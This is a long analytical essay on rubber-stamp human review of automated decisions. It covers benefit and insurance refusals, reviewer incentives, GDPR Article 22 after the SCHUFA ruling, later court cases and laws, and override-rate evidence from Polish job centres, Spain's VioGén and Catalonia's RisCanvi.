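Many accounts of the case also repeat that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the number to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we would have no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest is probably lower, but nobody has measured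 it.

Better figures exist for naviHealth's handling of requests to enter a nursing facility in the first place. They come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). According to the American Hospital Association's summary, naviHealth handled half of all such requests and refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients or their doctors appealed, but the reversal rate for all insurers was 95%, so the high rate doesn't set naviHealth apart. UnitedHealth Group says its coordinators have not used nH Predict for these requests since May 2023, so the figures are better evidence about naviHealth's reviewers than about nH Predict.

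UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, admits that the plan did not cover the services Lokken received after the refusal, denies nearly everything else of substance, and states that no court has certified a class. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

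### One click to accept, written reasons to refuse

Even without setting a target, an employer can discourage corrections by making them more work. The UK Home Office uses a tool, IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), that recommends next steps to officials in immigration enforcement cases. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it and publicized them in 2024. By its account, officials have to give a written explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The Home Office replied that officials review every recommendation individually.

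Requiring officials to give written reasons for overriding a program can help the agency find faults in it, and discourages overrides made on a whim or out of prejudice. But writing those reasons takes time. Naito calls this part of the work "response", and notes that drafting a reasoned rejection takes no less effort as the program becomes more accurate.

If the explanation takes 20 minutes, it costs a reviewer $30 at $90 an hour. That hardly matters to someone who would lose $500 by letting the error through. But if Pell loses only $25 on average, he is better off approving the refusal, even when he has read the file, found the closure notice and knows it is wrong to refuse.

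Reducing what a reviewer stands to lose affects doubtful cases most. A reviewer who would lose $500 by approving a wrong output should write the explanation whenever he thinks there is more than a 6% chance that the output is wrong. If he would lose $50, he should write it only when he thinks the chance is at least 60%. With the smaller loss, an agency would count fewer overrides and might conclude that its officials agreed with the program.

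### A share of the savings

Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. HEALTH CARE un-covered counted fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026, Medicare began testing wider use of these reviews in six states through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Technology companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent.

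The terms Medicare announced in 2025 include several safeguards. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse, and the companies' pay depends partly on measures of quality. Medicare audits the companies' decisions and can penalize improper refusals. The model excludes emergency care.

Requiring a clinician's signature is the weakest of these safeguards if the clinician's employer earns more by refusing care. Suppose a refused service would have cost $1,000 and the company keeps 10% of that. Each refusal, right or wrong, earns it $100. If Medicare audits one refusal in 50 and always recognizes a wrong one, the penalty must exceed $5,000 to make wrong refusals unprofitable. An appeal may help by eliminating that $100, but HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients appealed only about 12% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023.

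A share of the savings isn't always a bad incentive. If the refused treatment is useless, the company, the taxpayer and the patient all gain from stopping it. The payment also goes to the company and not directly to the clinician, who may be on a fixed salary. How much pressure the clinician feels depends on how the company treats its staff. The company could reward clinicians for catching wrong refusals, although each one they caught would reduce its income.

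### Blame without control

If reviewers don't look because they bear too little of the loss, they could be made to bear more of it, but this can turn them into what M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a concept closely related to the "liability sponge". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, in Naito's summary of the idea, a human in the loop absorbs the responsibility for a failure, which shields the technology and the organization that chose it from blame.

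If a newspaper discovers that the agency refused hundreds of valid claims, the agency can blame Pell, because it has his name and a timestamp for each one. He had the formal authority to stop the refusals, but others decided that the program could skip attachments and gave two people 500 claims a day.

Unfairness is one objection to blaming him. Another is that it may not make him check. He can always protect himself by rejecting an output without reading it. Suppose that this costs him $45 on average, in complaints and repeated work. The other figures are as before: a 2% error rate, a review that costs $15, and a detection rate of 70%. If he is liable for every error that gets past him, his expected costs per case are these:

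| His liability for one wrong approval | Approve unread | Review, then decide | Reject unread | Cheapest for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10 | $18 | $45 | Approve unread |
| $2,000 | $40 | $27 | $45 | Review |
| $10,000 | $200 | $75 | $45 | Reject unread |

In this example, the reviewer checks only if his liability is between about $1,070 and $5,000. He approves without looking if it is lower and rejects without looking if it is higher. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal approves a proposal because its average value to her is positive, but heavy liability means that approving no longer has a positive average value for the reviewer.

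The reviewer rejects cases defensively because of errors he would miss even if he looked. At $10,000 each, those errors account for $60 of the $75 in the middle column. If he is liable only when he fails to make a proper check, a review costs him $15 however large the penalty, and rejecting unread is never the cheapest choice. Personal liability can therefore increase checking, provided he is penalized for not looking instead of for being wrong. The agency would then need some way to establish whether he looked, since his signature is not evidence that he did.

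The reviewer must also have had time to look. If his queue leaves him 100 seconds per claim and a proper review takes ten minutes, he can't properly review most claims. For those claims, a higher penalty can only move him from approving them unread to rejecting them unread.

In practice, the expected penalty for approving without looking seems to be low for many reviewers, because even a severe penalty deters little if it is almost never imposed. Swearing to facts one hasn't checked can be a crime, but the people who signed American foreclosure affidavits did it anyway. Ralph Gulko's law firm had to pay $1,000 in damages for his four-second approval.

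Employers also tend to punish one kind of mistake more than the other. If Dunne's agency disciplines staff for paying invalid claims but not for refusing valid ones, tougher discipline will make Pell more willing to sign refusals. At an agency where the program mostly proposes payments, the same discipline might make him read more carefully or just refuse more people.

Aghion and Tirole mention that some legal scholars think liability should depend on real authority, so a parent company or director that oversees few subsidiaries or activities should be liable for more of what goes wrong in each. Applied to sign-off, this view would make a reviewer with ten files a day more liable for each one than a reviewer with 250. The person who set the caseload, and who can change it, would bear the rest of the liability.

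## Token human review under GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA

If Rita Dunne lived in the European Union, the legality of her agency's refusal could depend on whether Tom Pell had really reviewed her claim. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. The restriction doesn't apply if Pell's review was genuine, but if it was only token, the refusal counts as a fully automated decision, which the agency may have had no right to issue.

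Article 22 doesn't mention token review. European regulators addressed it in guidelines, and the EU's highest court later addressed it indirectly in SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Neither the guidelines nor the ruling sets a minimum time for reviewing a file.

### The parts of Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing Dunne unemployment benefit has a legal effect because the law entitles her to claim it. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example of a decision the article covers.

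Article 22 is worded as a right, but it works as a ban. In the SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union called it a "prohibition in principle", which an organization can break even if nobody complains. The ban would therefore apply even if Dunne didn't object or know that a program was involved.

An organization may still let a machine decide alone if the decision is

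- necessary for a contract with the person,
- authorized by EU or national law that also protects the person's rights, or
- based on the person's explicit consent.

Dunne's agency would probably need a law authorizing the practice, because she has no contract with the agency and her consent would hardly be free when she needs the money. Even with such a law, extra conditions apply if the decision rests on sensitive data. This could matter in the late-filing example, where a hospital stay excuses Dunne.

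People keep some protection when an exception applies. If a contract or consent allowed the automated decision, they can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. If a law authorized the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that those safeguards must include at least the same rights. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

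If Pell's involvement is real, Article 22 does not apply and Dunne loses these rights, though she keeps her ordinary appeal and the GDPR's other protections. An organization that wants to automate without the Article 22 safeguards therefore has a reason to employ reviewers and let them do as little as possible. An organization that gets this wrong can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover under the GDPR, whichever is higher.

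### Authority, competence and the relevant data

In WP251, guidance adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, European data-protection regulators warn that an organization can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies a machine's results without any influence on the outcome, the regulators still regard the decision as solely automated. For the review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

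Pell has at least formal authority because his screen lets him turn a refusal into a payment. A clerk who could only approve the program's recommendations wouldn't have it. Pell's competence depends partly on what the agency has taught him. If nobody told him that the program skips attachments, he doesn't know where its recommendations are most likely to be wrong.

The requirement to consider all the relevant data is probably the hardest to meet. Pell fails it if he never opens the closure notice. Cigna's medical directors, who reportedly saw no patient records, would fail it too.

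WP251 doesn't bind the courts, and it gives no minimum review time or override rate. It does say that organizations should record how much humans are involved and at what stage. The GDPR also requires organizations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so an agency that has only Pell's name and a timestamp may struggle to answer a regulator's questions.

### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information about consumers, including a score that predicts whether a person will repay. After SCHUFA gave a bank negative information about a woman whom the court calls OQ, the bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), by Nathan Genicot, SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its methods in general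 terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court answered that it was. Its argument has five steps:

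1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if that decision is based solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. "Decision" is a broad term. The GDPR doesn't define it, and the preamble allows that it "may include a measure", so it can cover the calculation of a credit score.
3. SCHUFA calculates the score by automated profiling, so the decision is solely automated.
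4. When a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore affects the consumer significantly.
5. Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision under Article 22, where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The third step matters most for token review. The Court applied the word "solely" to the making of the score, not to the refusal of the loan, so it never had to ask whether anyone at the bank had properly reviewed OQ's application. A loan officer could spend an hour on each file, and SCHUFA's calculation would still be fully automated. The officer's review would matter only to the fourth step, and only if it led the bank to stop refusing nearly everyone with a low score.

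The Court reasoned that without this reading, organizations could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If only the bank made a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation of the automated logic from SCHUFA, the company that understood the score. She might be able to demand one from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't have the information.

EU courts routinely interpret legislation in light of its purpose, and Article 22 would do little for borrowers if a lender could escape it by buying the decisive score from another company. This supports the Court's reading, although a gap in protection doesn't prove that the law already fills it, and the Court might instead have required banks to obtain the explanation from SCHUFA before using its scores.

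### What SCHUFA left open

The Court left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law authorized SCHUFA's scoring, so it didn't rule the scoring unlawful. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts that German law did authorize it, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

The finding that banks refuse low scorers "in almost all cases" also came from the Wiesbaden court. The Court of Justice interpreted the law on that basis and didn't investigate lenders' practices itself. SCHUFA said after the ruling that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. If another court found this true of a particular lender, the same score might not count as a decision under Article 22.

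The Court also did not set a threshold for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. A lender that refuses 99 out of 100 low scorers presumably does, but the judgment does not make clear whether 80 would be enough. The answer also depends on which cases one counts. Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 applicants have low scores and the bank refuses 98 of them. It also refuses 200 of the 900 applicants with good scores because of their income or debts. The bank has departed from the score in 202 cases, or about 20% of the total, which suggests independent judgment, but it has done so for only 2% of the applicants with low scores.

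Genicot points out that a credit agency has to give people certain information before it knows how its customers will use their scores. The same score may be a decision at one bank and only one factor among several at another. He suggests that one solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision.

Lawyers can read the ruling narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, it closes a gap that arises only when one organization produces the score and another acts on it. The Court's formal answer mentions a credit agency and a third party, and an agency that runs its own program can be required to explain that program. On this reading, a court hearing Dunne's claim would only have to ask whether Pell's review was real.

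On the broad reading, any automated output that largely determines what happens to someone is a decision, even if the output stays within a single organization. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information took this view on the day of the judgment. Its *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) applies the reasoning to AI systems that pre-sort job applications or select patients for a medical study. It concludes that whoever makes the final decision needs expertise and enough time to scrutinize the machine's proposal. These conditions are sensible, but the Court did not mention either of them.

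If Pell approves everything unread, the narrow and broad readings hardly differ. His refusals are solely automated under WP251, and on the broad reading the program's recommendations are decisions too. The readings differ more when a competent reviewer studies each file but gives the program's estimate so much weight that it nearly always prevails. Article 22 doesn't cover that reviewer's decisions on the narrow reading, but it may on the broad one. The broad reading better fits the Court's concern about circumvention, but it makes it harder for an organization to know when its reviewers have done enough.

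### Reviewers at Uber and in Austrian job centres

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal assessed the human review behind Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that software flagged suspicious activity, a specialist team investigated, and two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. It treated the deactivations as automated decisions, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation.

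In a companion case against another ride-hailing company, Ola, the appeal court ordered Ola to disclose information about automated decisions that used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". These decisions affected the work Ola offered drivers.

The Uber ruling depended on evidence of what the company's employees had contributed, which the court expected the company to provide. The drivers couldn't see how the fraud team worked, so they could hardly have proved rubber-stamping themselves. A rule that two people must agree doesn't show what either contributed, because both may rely on the same flag. Judge Drozd's reading of Cigna's insurance policies relied on a similar distinction between a doctor who decides and one who pushes a button, though he was interpreting a contract.

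The Austrian case concerned a program meant to help counsellors at the public employment service, the AMS. It used data such as age, gender, education and previous employment to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work, and sorted them into groups with high, medium or low chances. The group affected what support each person could get, but counsellors would make the final decision.

Austria's data-protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, but a federal court overturned the ban because counsellors made the final decision. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. Applying SCHUFA, it held that the program's estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined which group a person was placed in, even if a counsellor made the final decision. The lower court therefore had to examine how much the counsellors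 would rely on the estimate.

The employment service both used the estimate and made the later decision, so the Austrian judges evidently didn't think that SCHUFA applies only when a score passes between companies. Their ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries, but it supports the broad reading. It was also hard to prove how counsellors would use the system, because the service had not yet put it into full operation. Instructions telling counsellors to use their own judgment are some evidence of what they would do, but a busy counsellor may follow the program anyway.

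Regulators have also acted against companies that don't claim to have a reviewer. In 2025 the Hamburg commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit ratings and then failed to explain the decisions adequately. The dispute was over what the company had to tell these customers, which the Court of Justice had addressed earlier that year.

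### The explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had carried out the check, resisted giving details on the grounds of trade secrecy. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held (case C-203/22) that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach its result.

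The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake.

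Such an explanation could help Dunne more than Pell's signature. The agency might have to tell her that the program recommended refusal because her employer had recorded her departure as a resignation, and that it would have recommended payment if the employer had recorded a closure. She would spot the mistake at once. The explanation would also help Pell, who can't sensibly disagree with a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it.

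However, her clearest right to that explanation depends on the refusal being an automated decision under Article 22. If the agency successfully defends Pell's review as genuine, it may owe her less information about the program. Claimants therefore have a reason to argue that a review was token, even when they mainly want to find out what went wrong.

### Three clerks

We can apply these rules to three imaginary clerks, Ana, Ben and Cleo. Suppose Dunne's agency buys its recommendations from an outside company, as banks buy credit scores, so that SCHUFA clearly applies. Each clerk receives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and has the power to change them.

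| Clerk | How the clerk works | Recommendations followed | Does the clerk meet the WP251 test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Reads every file in full | 100% | Probably |
| Ben | Spends ten seconds on each file | Nearly all | Only if the relevant data fit on one screen |
| Cleo | Overrides 5% at random, without reading | 95% | No |

Ana has authority and considers the data, and we can assume she is trained. But WP251 also refers to "actual influence" on the result, and she has never changed a result. The counterfactual test for rubber-stamping is fairer to reviewers who rightly agree with recommendations, but Ana does badly on that too, because she read 50 wrong recommendations and approved them all. Her competence is in doubt if the files contained anything that could have revealed the errors; otherwise, she may still be a conscientious reviewer.

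Ana's review is harder to defend under SCHUFA because every negative recommendation leads to a refusal, the same pattern that persuaded the Court that lenders drew strongly on scores. In principle, a reviewer who reaches her own conclusion and then finds that the program agrees isn't drawing on the program. But Ana sees the program's recommendation before she starts, so her agency would need evidence that she doesn't depend on it.

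Ben has the power to decide claims, but ten seconds is too little time to use it for most of them. He can compare two dates in that time but can't open an attachment, so his review might be real for late claims and token for the rest. No provision of the GDPR prohibits a ten-second review, so a regulator would have to show that he couldn't have considered what mattered in that time, as the Hamburg commissioner's emphasis on "enough time" implies.

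Cleo is the hardest case for anyone who relies on the word "solely", because she influences the results and the program doesn't determine them alone. But of her 50 random overrides, about 2.5 will correct an error and 47.5 will reverse a correct recommendation. Claimants would be better off with no reviewer, because the agency ends up with about 95 wrong decisions instead of 50.

WP251 sensibly doesn't count Cleo's review as meaningful oversight, because she doesn't consider the data. SCHUFA probably leads to the same result, since the agency follows the recommendations 95% of the time, which would seem to be "almost all cases". A regulator that judged reviewers by how often they disagreed with the machine would prefer Cleo to Ana.

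### Britain, California and the AI Act

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 tries to write the idea of real human involvement into law. It replaced the British version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Whoever judges this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count.

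Britain also relaxed the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Organizations may generally make significant decisions automatically, though tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. They must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender whose reviewers have no meaningful influence may still have acted lawfully if it provided those safeguards. It therefore has less reason than a German lender to add a token reviewer, but it could still want one to avoid dealing with objections.

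California's privacy regulator finalized rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they define human involvement more precisely than the European texts. The reviewer must

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output,
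- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Ben would fail the middle requirement in most cases, and Cleo in all of them. Ana would probably pass. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that is a key factor in it. The regulator dropped this wording, which moved California's rules further from SCHUFA. A lender there can follow a score almost every time without triggering the rules, if somebody properly analyses each case. The rules cover businesses but not government agencies, so they wouldn't protect Dunne.

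Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

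| Law | What it requires of the human | What follows if the review is only token |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with WP251 | Authority, competence and consideration of all relevant data | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement | The decision is usually allowed, with safeguards |
| California's rules | Understanding, analysis and authority | The business owes notice and access, and usually a way to opt out |
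| EU AI Act | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | The supplier or user may have broken its duties, but the decision isn't automatically void |

The AI Act has the advantage that its duties still apply when a person makes the final decision, so they bind Pell's agency whether or not he reads the files. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, even if those decisions weren't solely automated. The Act's weakness is that a supplier can meet its design duties by providing a screen that Pell never uses properly. Whether he does his job is then a matter for the agency's duties.

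Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Parliament and the Council adopted amendments in June 2026 that delay the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the compromise behind the amendments, which sets new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that judge claims like Dunne's.

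### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The parts relevant to human review would have rewritten the right not to be subject to automated decisions as a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions, and made the contract exception easier to use.

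EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the rewrite would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. "Forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" are logically equivalent when the conditions are identical, but the wording could still matter in a doubtful case because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly. The new wording might also weaken the Court's view that an organization breaks the law even if nobody invokes the right.

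The change to the contract exception is more concrete. At present, an organization must show that an automated decision is necessary for the contract, and a critic can object that it isn't if an employee could have made the decision. WP251 accepts that volume sometimes makes human review impractical, as when an employer must shortlist candidates from tens of thousands of applications. Under the proposal, a human's ability to make the decision would no longer count against automation, so a lender with 50 loan applications a day could rely on the exception almost as easily as one with 50,000.

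Governments in the Council of the EU, which must agree the law with the European Parliament, disliked parts of this. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, except under specific conditions. The Council of the EU (2026) circulated that draft in May. It appears to keep the Commission's point about necessity in its preamble. It also appears to call for organizations to use the less intrusive method when automated methods are equally effective.

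The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a June note, records that many governments had complained about the lack of an impact assessment, particularly for GDPR changes that could affect fundamental rights. The Council still agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* doesn't mention Article 22, so the May draft is a better guide to the Council's thinking on it, though the wording may have changed since.

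National leaders had wanted a final agreement before the end of 2026. In late November, however, negotiations were still on hold because the Parliament had not adopted its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the two institutions agree, the original Article 22 remains in force.

The Council's May draft would keep the word "solely", so it wouldn't make a token review count as a real one. A wider contract exception could make token reviewers unnecessary for lenders, though, because a lender that may automate openly doesn't need an employee's nominal approval to stay outside Article 22. It would have to offer a human review to customers who asked for one. Some customers would benefit, since a person who examines one disputed refusal may do more good than a clerk who approves 500 without reading them.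 But if as few customers ask as Cigna expected to appeal, nobody will look at most refusals. The change wouldn't help an agency like Dunne's, which has no contract with the people whose claims it refuses.

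## How to tell a rubber stamp from a reviewer who rightly agrees

Careful and careless reviewers both sign off on correct outputs, so telling them apart requires seeing what each does with a wrong one.

The easiest figure for an agency to publish is the override rate. It depends on three quantities:

- p, the share of outputs that are wrong
- d, the reviewer's detection rate
- f, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects

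override rate = pd + (1 − p)f

This formula doesn't include the errors that get through, p(1 − d), so two offices with the same override rate can let errors through at very different rates.

| Per 10,000 cases | Office A: p = 1%, d = 90%, f = 0.1% | Office B: p = 10%, d = 10%, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 100 |
| Correct outputs overridden | About 10 | 0 |
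| Override rate | About 1% | 1% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 900 |

The formula also makes the test for rubber-stamping exact. A reviewer is more likely to sign a correct output than a wrong one only if d is greater than f. For someone who approves everything, both are 0. For Cleo, the imaginary clerk who overrode 5% of recommendations at random, both are 5%. Tom Pell caught 15 of 50 errors and spoiled 5 of 950 correct outputs, so his d is 30% and his f is about 0.5%. His signature is therefore evidence that an output is right, though weak evidence.

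Reviewers can't catch more errors than they make overrides, so the share of errors they catch (d) can't exceed the override rate divided by the program's error rate (p). In Office B, that ceiling is 1% ÷ 10%, or 10%. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence of rubber-stamping if someone has shown independently that the program is often wrong, but it proves very little otherwise.

### The 0.58% in Polish job centres

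In 2014, Polish job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third got the lowest profile and lost access to most programmes. A counsellor interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the resulting profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. These figures are consistent because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two.

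If 5% of the profiles were wrong, the counsellors caught at most 12% of the errors. Nobody has measured the real error rate, but there are reasons to think it wasn't tiny. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, argue that the program used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. Mazur found discrepancies between the algorithm and Polish law, so a profile could follow the program's rules and still be wrong.

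Counsellors probably had reasons other than trust for leaving the profiles unchanged. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44% of job centres in an official evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work. It attributes the few overrides mainly to lack of time, and also to fear of supervisors. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) sorts the influences on Polish counsellors into policy, organizational, professional and technological ones, but an override rate doesn't distinguish between them.

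The 0.58% override rate also doesn't count what counsellors did before the program produced a profile. One question, about obstacles to finding work, had 22 possible answers, and homelessness wasn't among them. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the missing address, and a lack of job-search skills if she thought it was hygiene. A counsellor who knows roughly how the answers affect the score can get the profile she wants without overriding it. The low rate may leave out much human judgment, both good and bad.

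These are early figures. After Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

### Risk scores in Spain and Catalonia

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers fill in a form with 35 risk indicators. A program called VioGén then rates her risk of further violence on a five-level scale, with "extreme" the highest, and the rating affects how much police protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers left the rating unchanged in 95% of cases, but its source for that figure dates from 2014. Officials gave about the same figure in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either practice had hardly changed in ten years or the officials were repeating an old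 number. The government then announced a major overhaul of the program, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so the 95% figure may not describe what officers do now.

At one point Eticas writes instead that 95% of *officers* left the rating unchanged, which is different from the share of ratings left unchanged. In Poland, for example, about half the counsellors had never changed a profile, but counsellors as a group left more than 99% of profiles unchanged.

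Under VioGén's rules, officers could raise a rating but not lower it, so the 5% of ratings they changed were all ones they considered too low. That figure can't show whether they noticed any that were too high.

In Spain, about 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk reported further harm, according to The New York Times. These two groups made up 45% and 42% of active cases in 2021. If the same rates applied to the 2021 cases, about 9.5% of all the women were rated at negligible or low risk and then reported further harm. That is nearly twice the share of ratings that officers raised.

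Some of these cases may not be errors that the officers missed. A low risk isn't zero, and if one in seven women in the low-risk group suffers further harm, the rating may have fairly summarized what the police knew. A rate of one in twelve among women rated "negligible" is harder to reconcile with that word. We would need to know that a woman's file supported a higher rating before we could call hers wrong.

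The ratings seem to have had some value, even though the New York Times found that 55 of 98 murdered women in a judicial review had negligible or low ratings. In 2021, 87% of active cases had those ratings, and the other 13% presumably accounted for the remaining 43 killings. On these rough figures, women with higher ratings were about five times as likely to be killed, so an officer who usually accepts the rating isn't being foolish. But we don't know how many of the 55 files contained warning signs that an attentive officer would have acted on.

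In Catalonia's prisons, a program called RisCanvi estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend, harm himself, be violent in prison or break the terms of his leave. Psychologists, social workers and other staff enter their assessments, and about a hundred "validators" decide whether the program's rating is right. A Catalan official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators reached the same conclusion as the program "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

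Eticas infers that people mostly accept RisCanvi's rating by default. That may be true, but validators who judged each case for themselves would also usually agree with a good program, especially when their colleagues supplied its inputs.

We need the program's error rate to calculate the validators' maximum detection rate. Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no* cites government sources who put RisCanvi's success at 75–80%. If this means that 20–25% of ratings are wrong, validators who change 5% catch at most a quarter of the errors. But "success" could mean something other than the share of ratings that are right. Official data published in 2014 showed that the program had rated 77% of reoffenders as medium or high risk, which is its sensitivity. An outside researcher used the same data to show that more than four in five of its predictions of reoffending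 were wrong. Neither number is p, the share of all ratings that are wrong.

Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) audited the algorithm without its validators. When the auditors counted only a high rating as a warning, the full version of RisCanvi missed 72% of the people who went on to reoffend violently and gave false warnings about 10% of those who didn't. These rates overstate how many errors a validator could have corrected, because nobody can foresee every crime from a file.

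Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that an official who contradicts VioGén or RisCanvi has to justify the decision and takes all the blame if it goes wrong. He concludes that human oversight of such systems is ineffective in practice. His argument about incentives is plausible, but agreement rates can't establish that oversight is ineffective. A European court applying SCHUFA might still use those rates as evidence that a score was decisive.

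### What review times can rule out

A 600-word file takes two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If the log shows that a reviewer approved it after 40 seconds, he didn't read all of it. A reviewer who took five minutes may have read it twice or taken a break.

The Polish interviews show what timing can establish. In December 2014 they lasted 5.2 minutes on average. The program filled in 8 of its 24 questions from existing records, which left about 20 seconds for each of the other 16. The next year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each of those 16 questions. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors didn't put some of the questions to people directly. That seems right, since 15 seconds is hardly enough for a person to explain what keeps him out of work, let alone for the counsellor to compare his explanation with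 22 possible answers.

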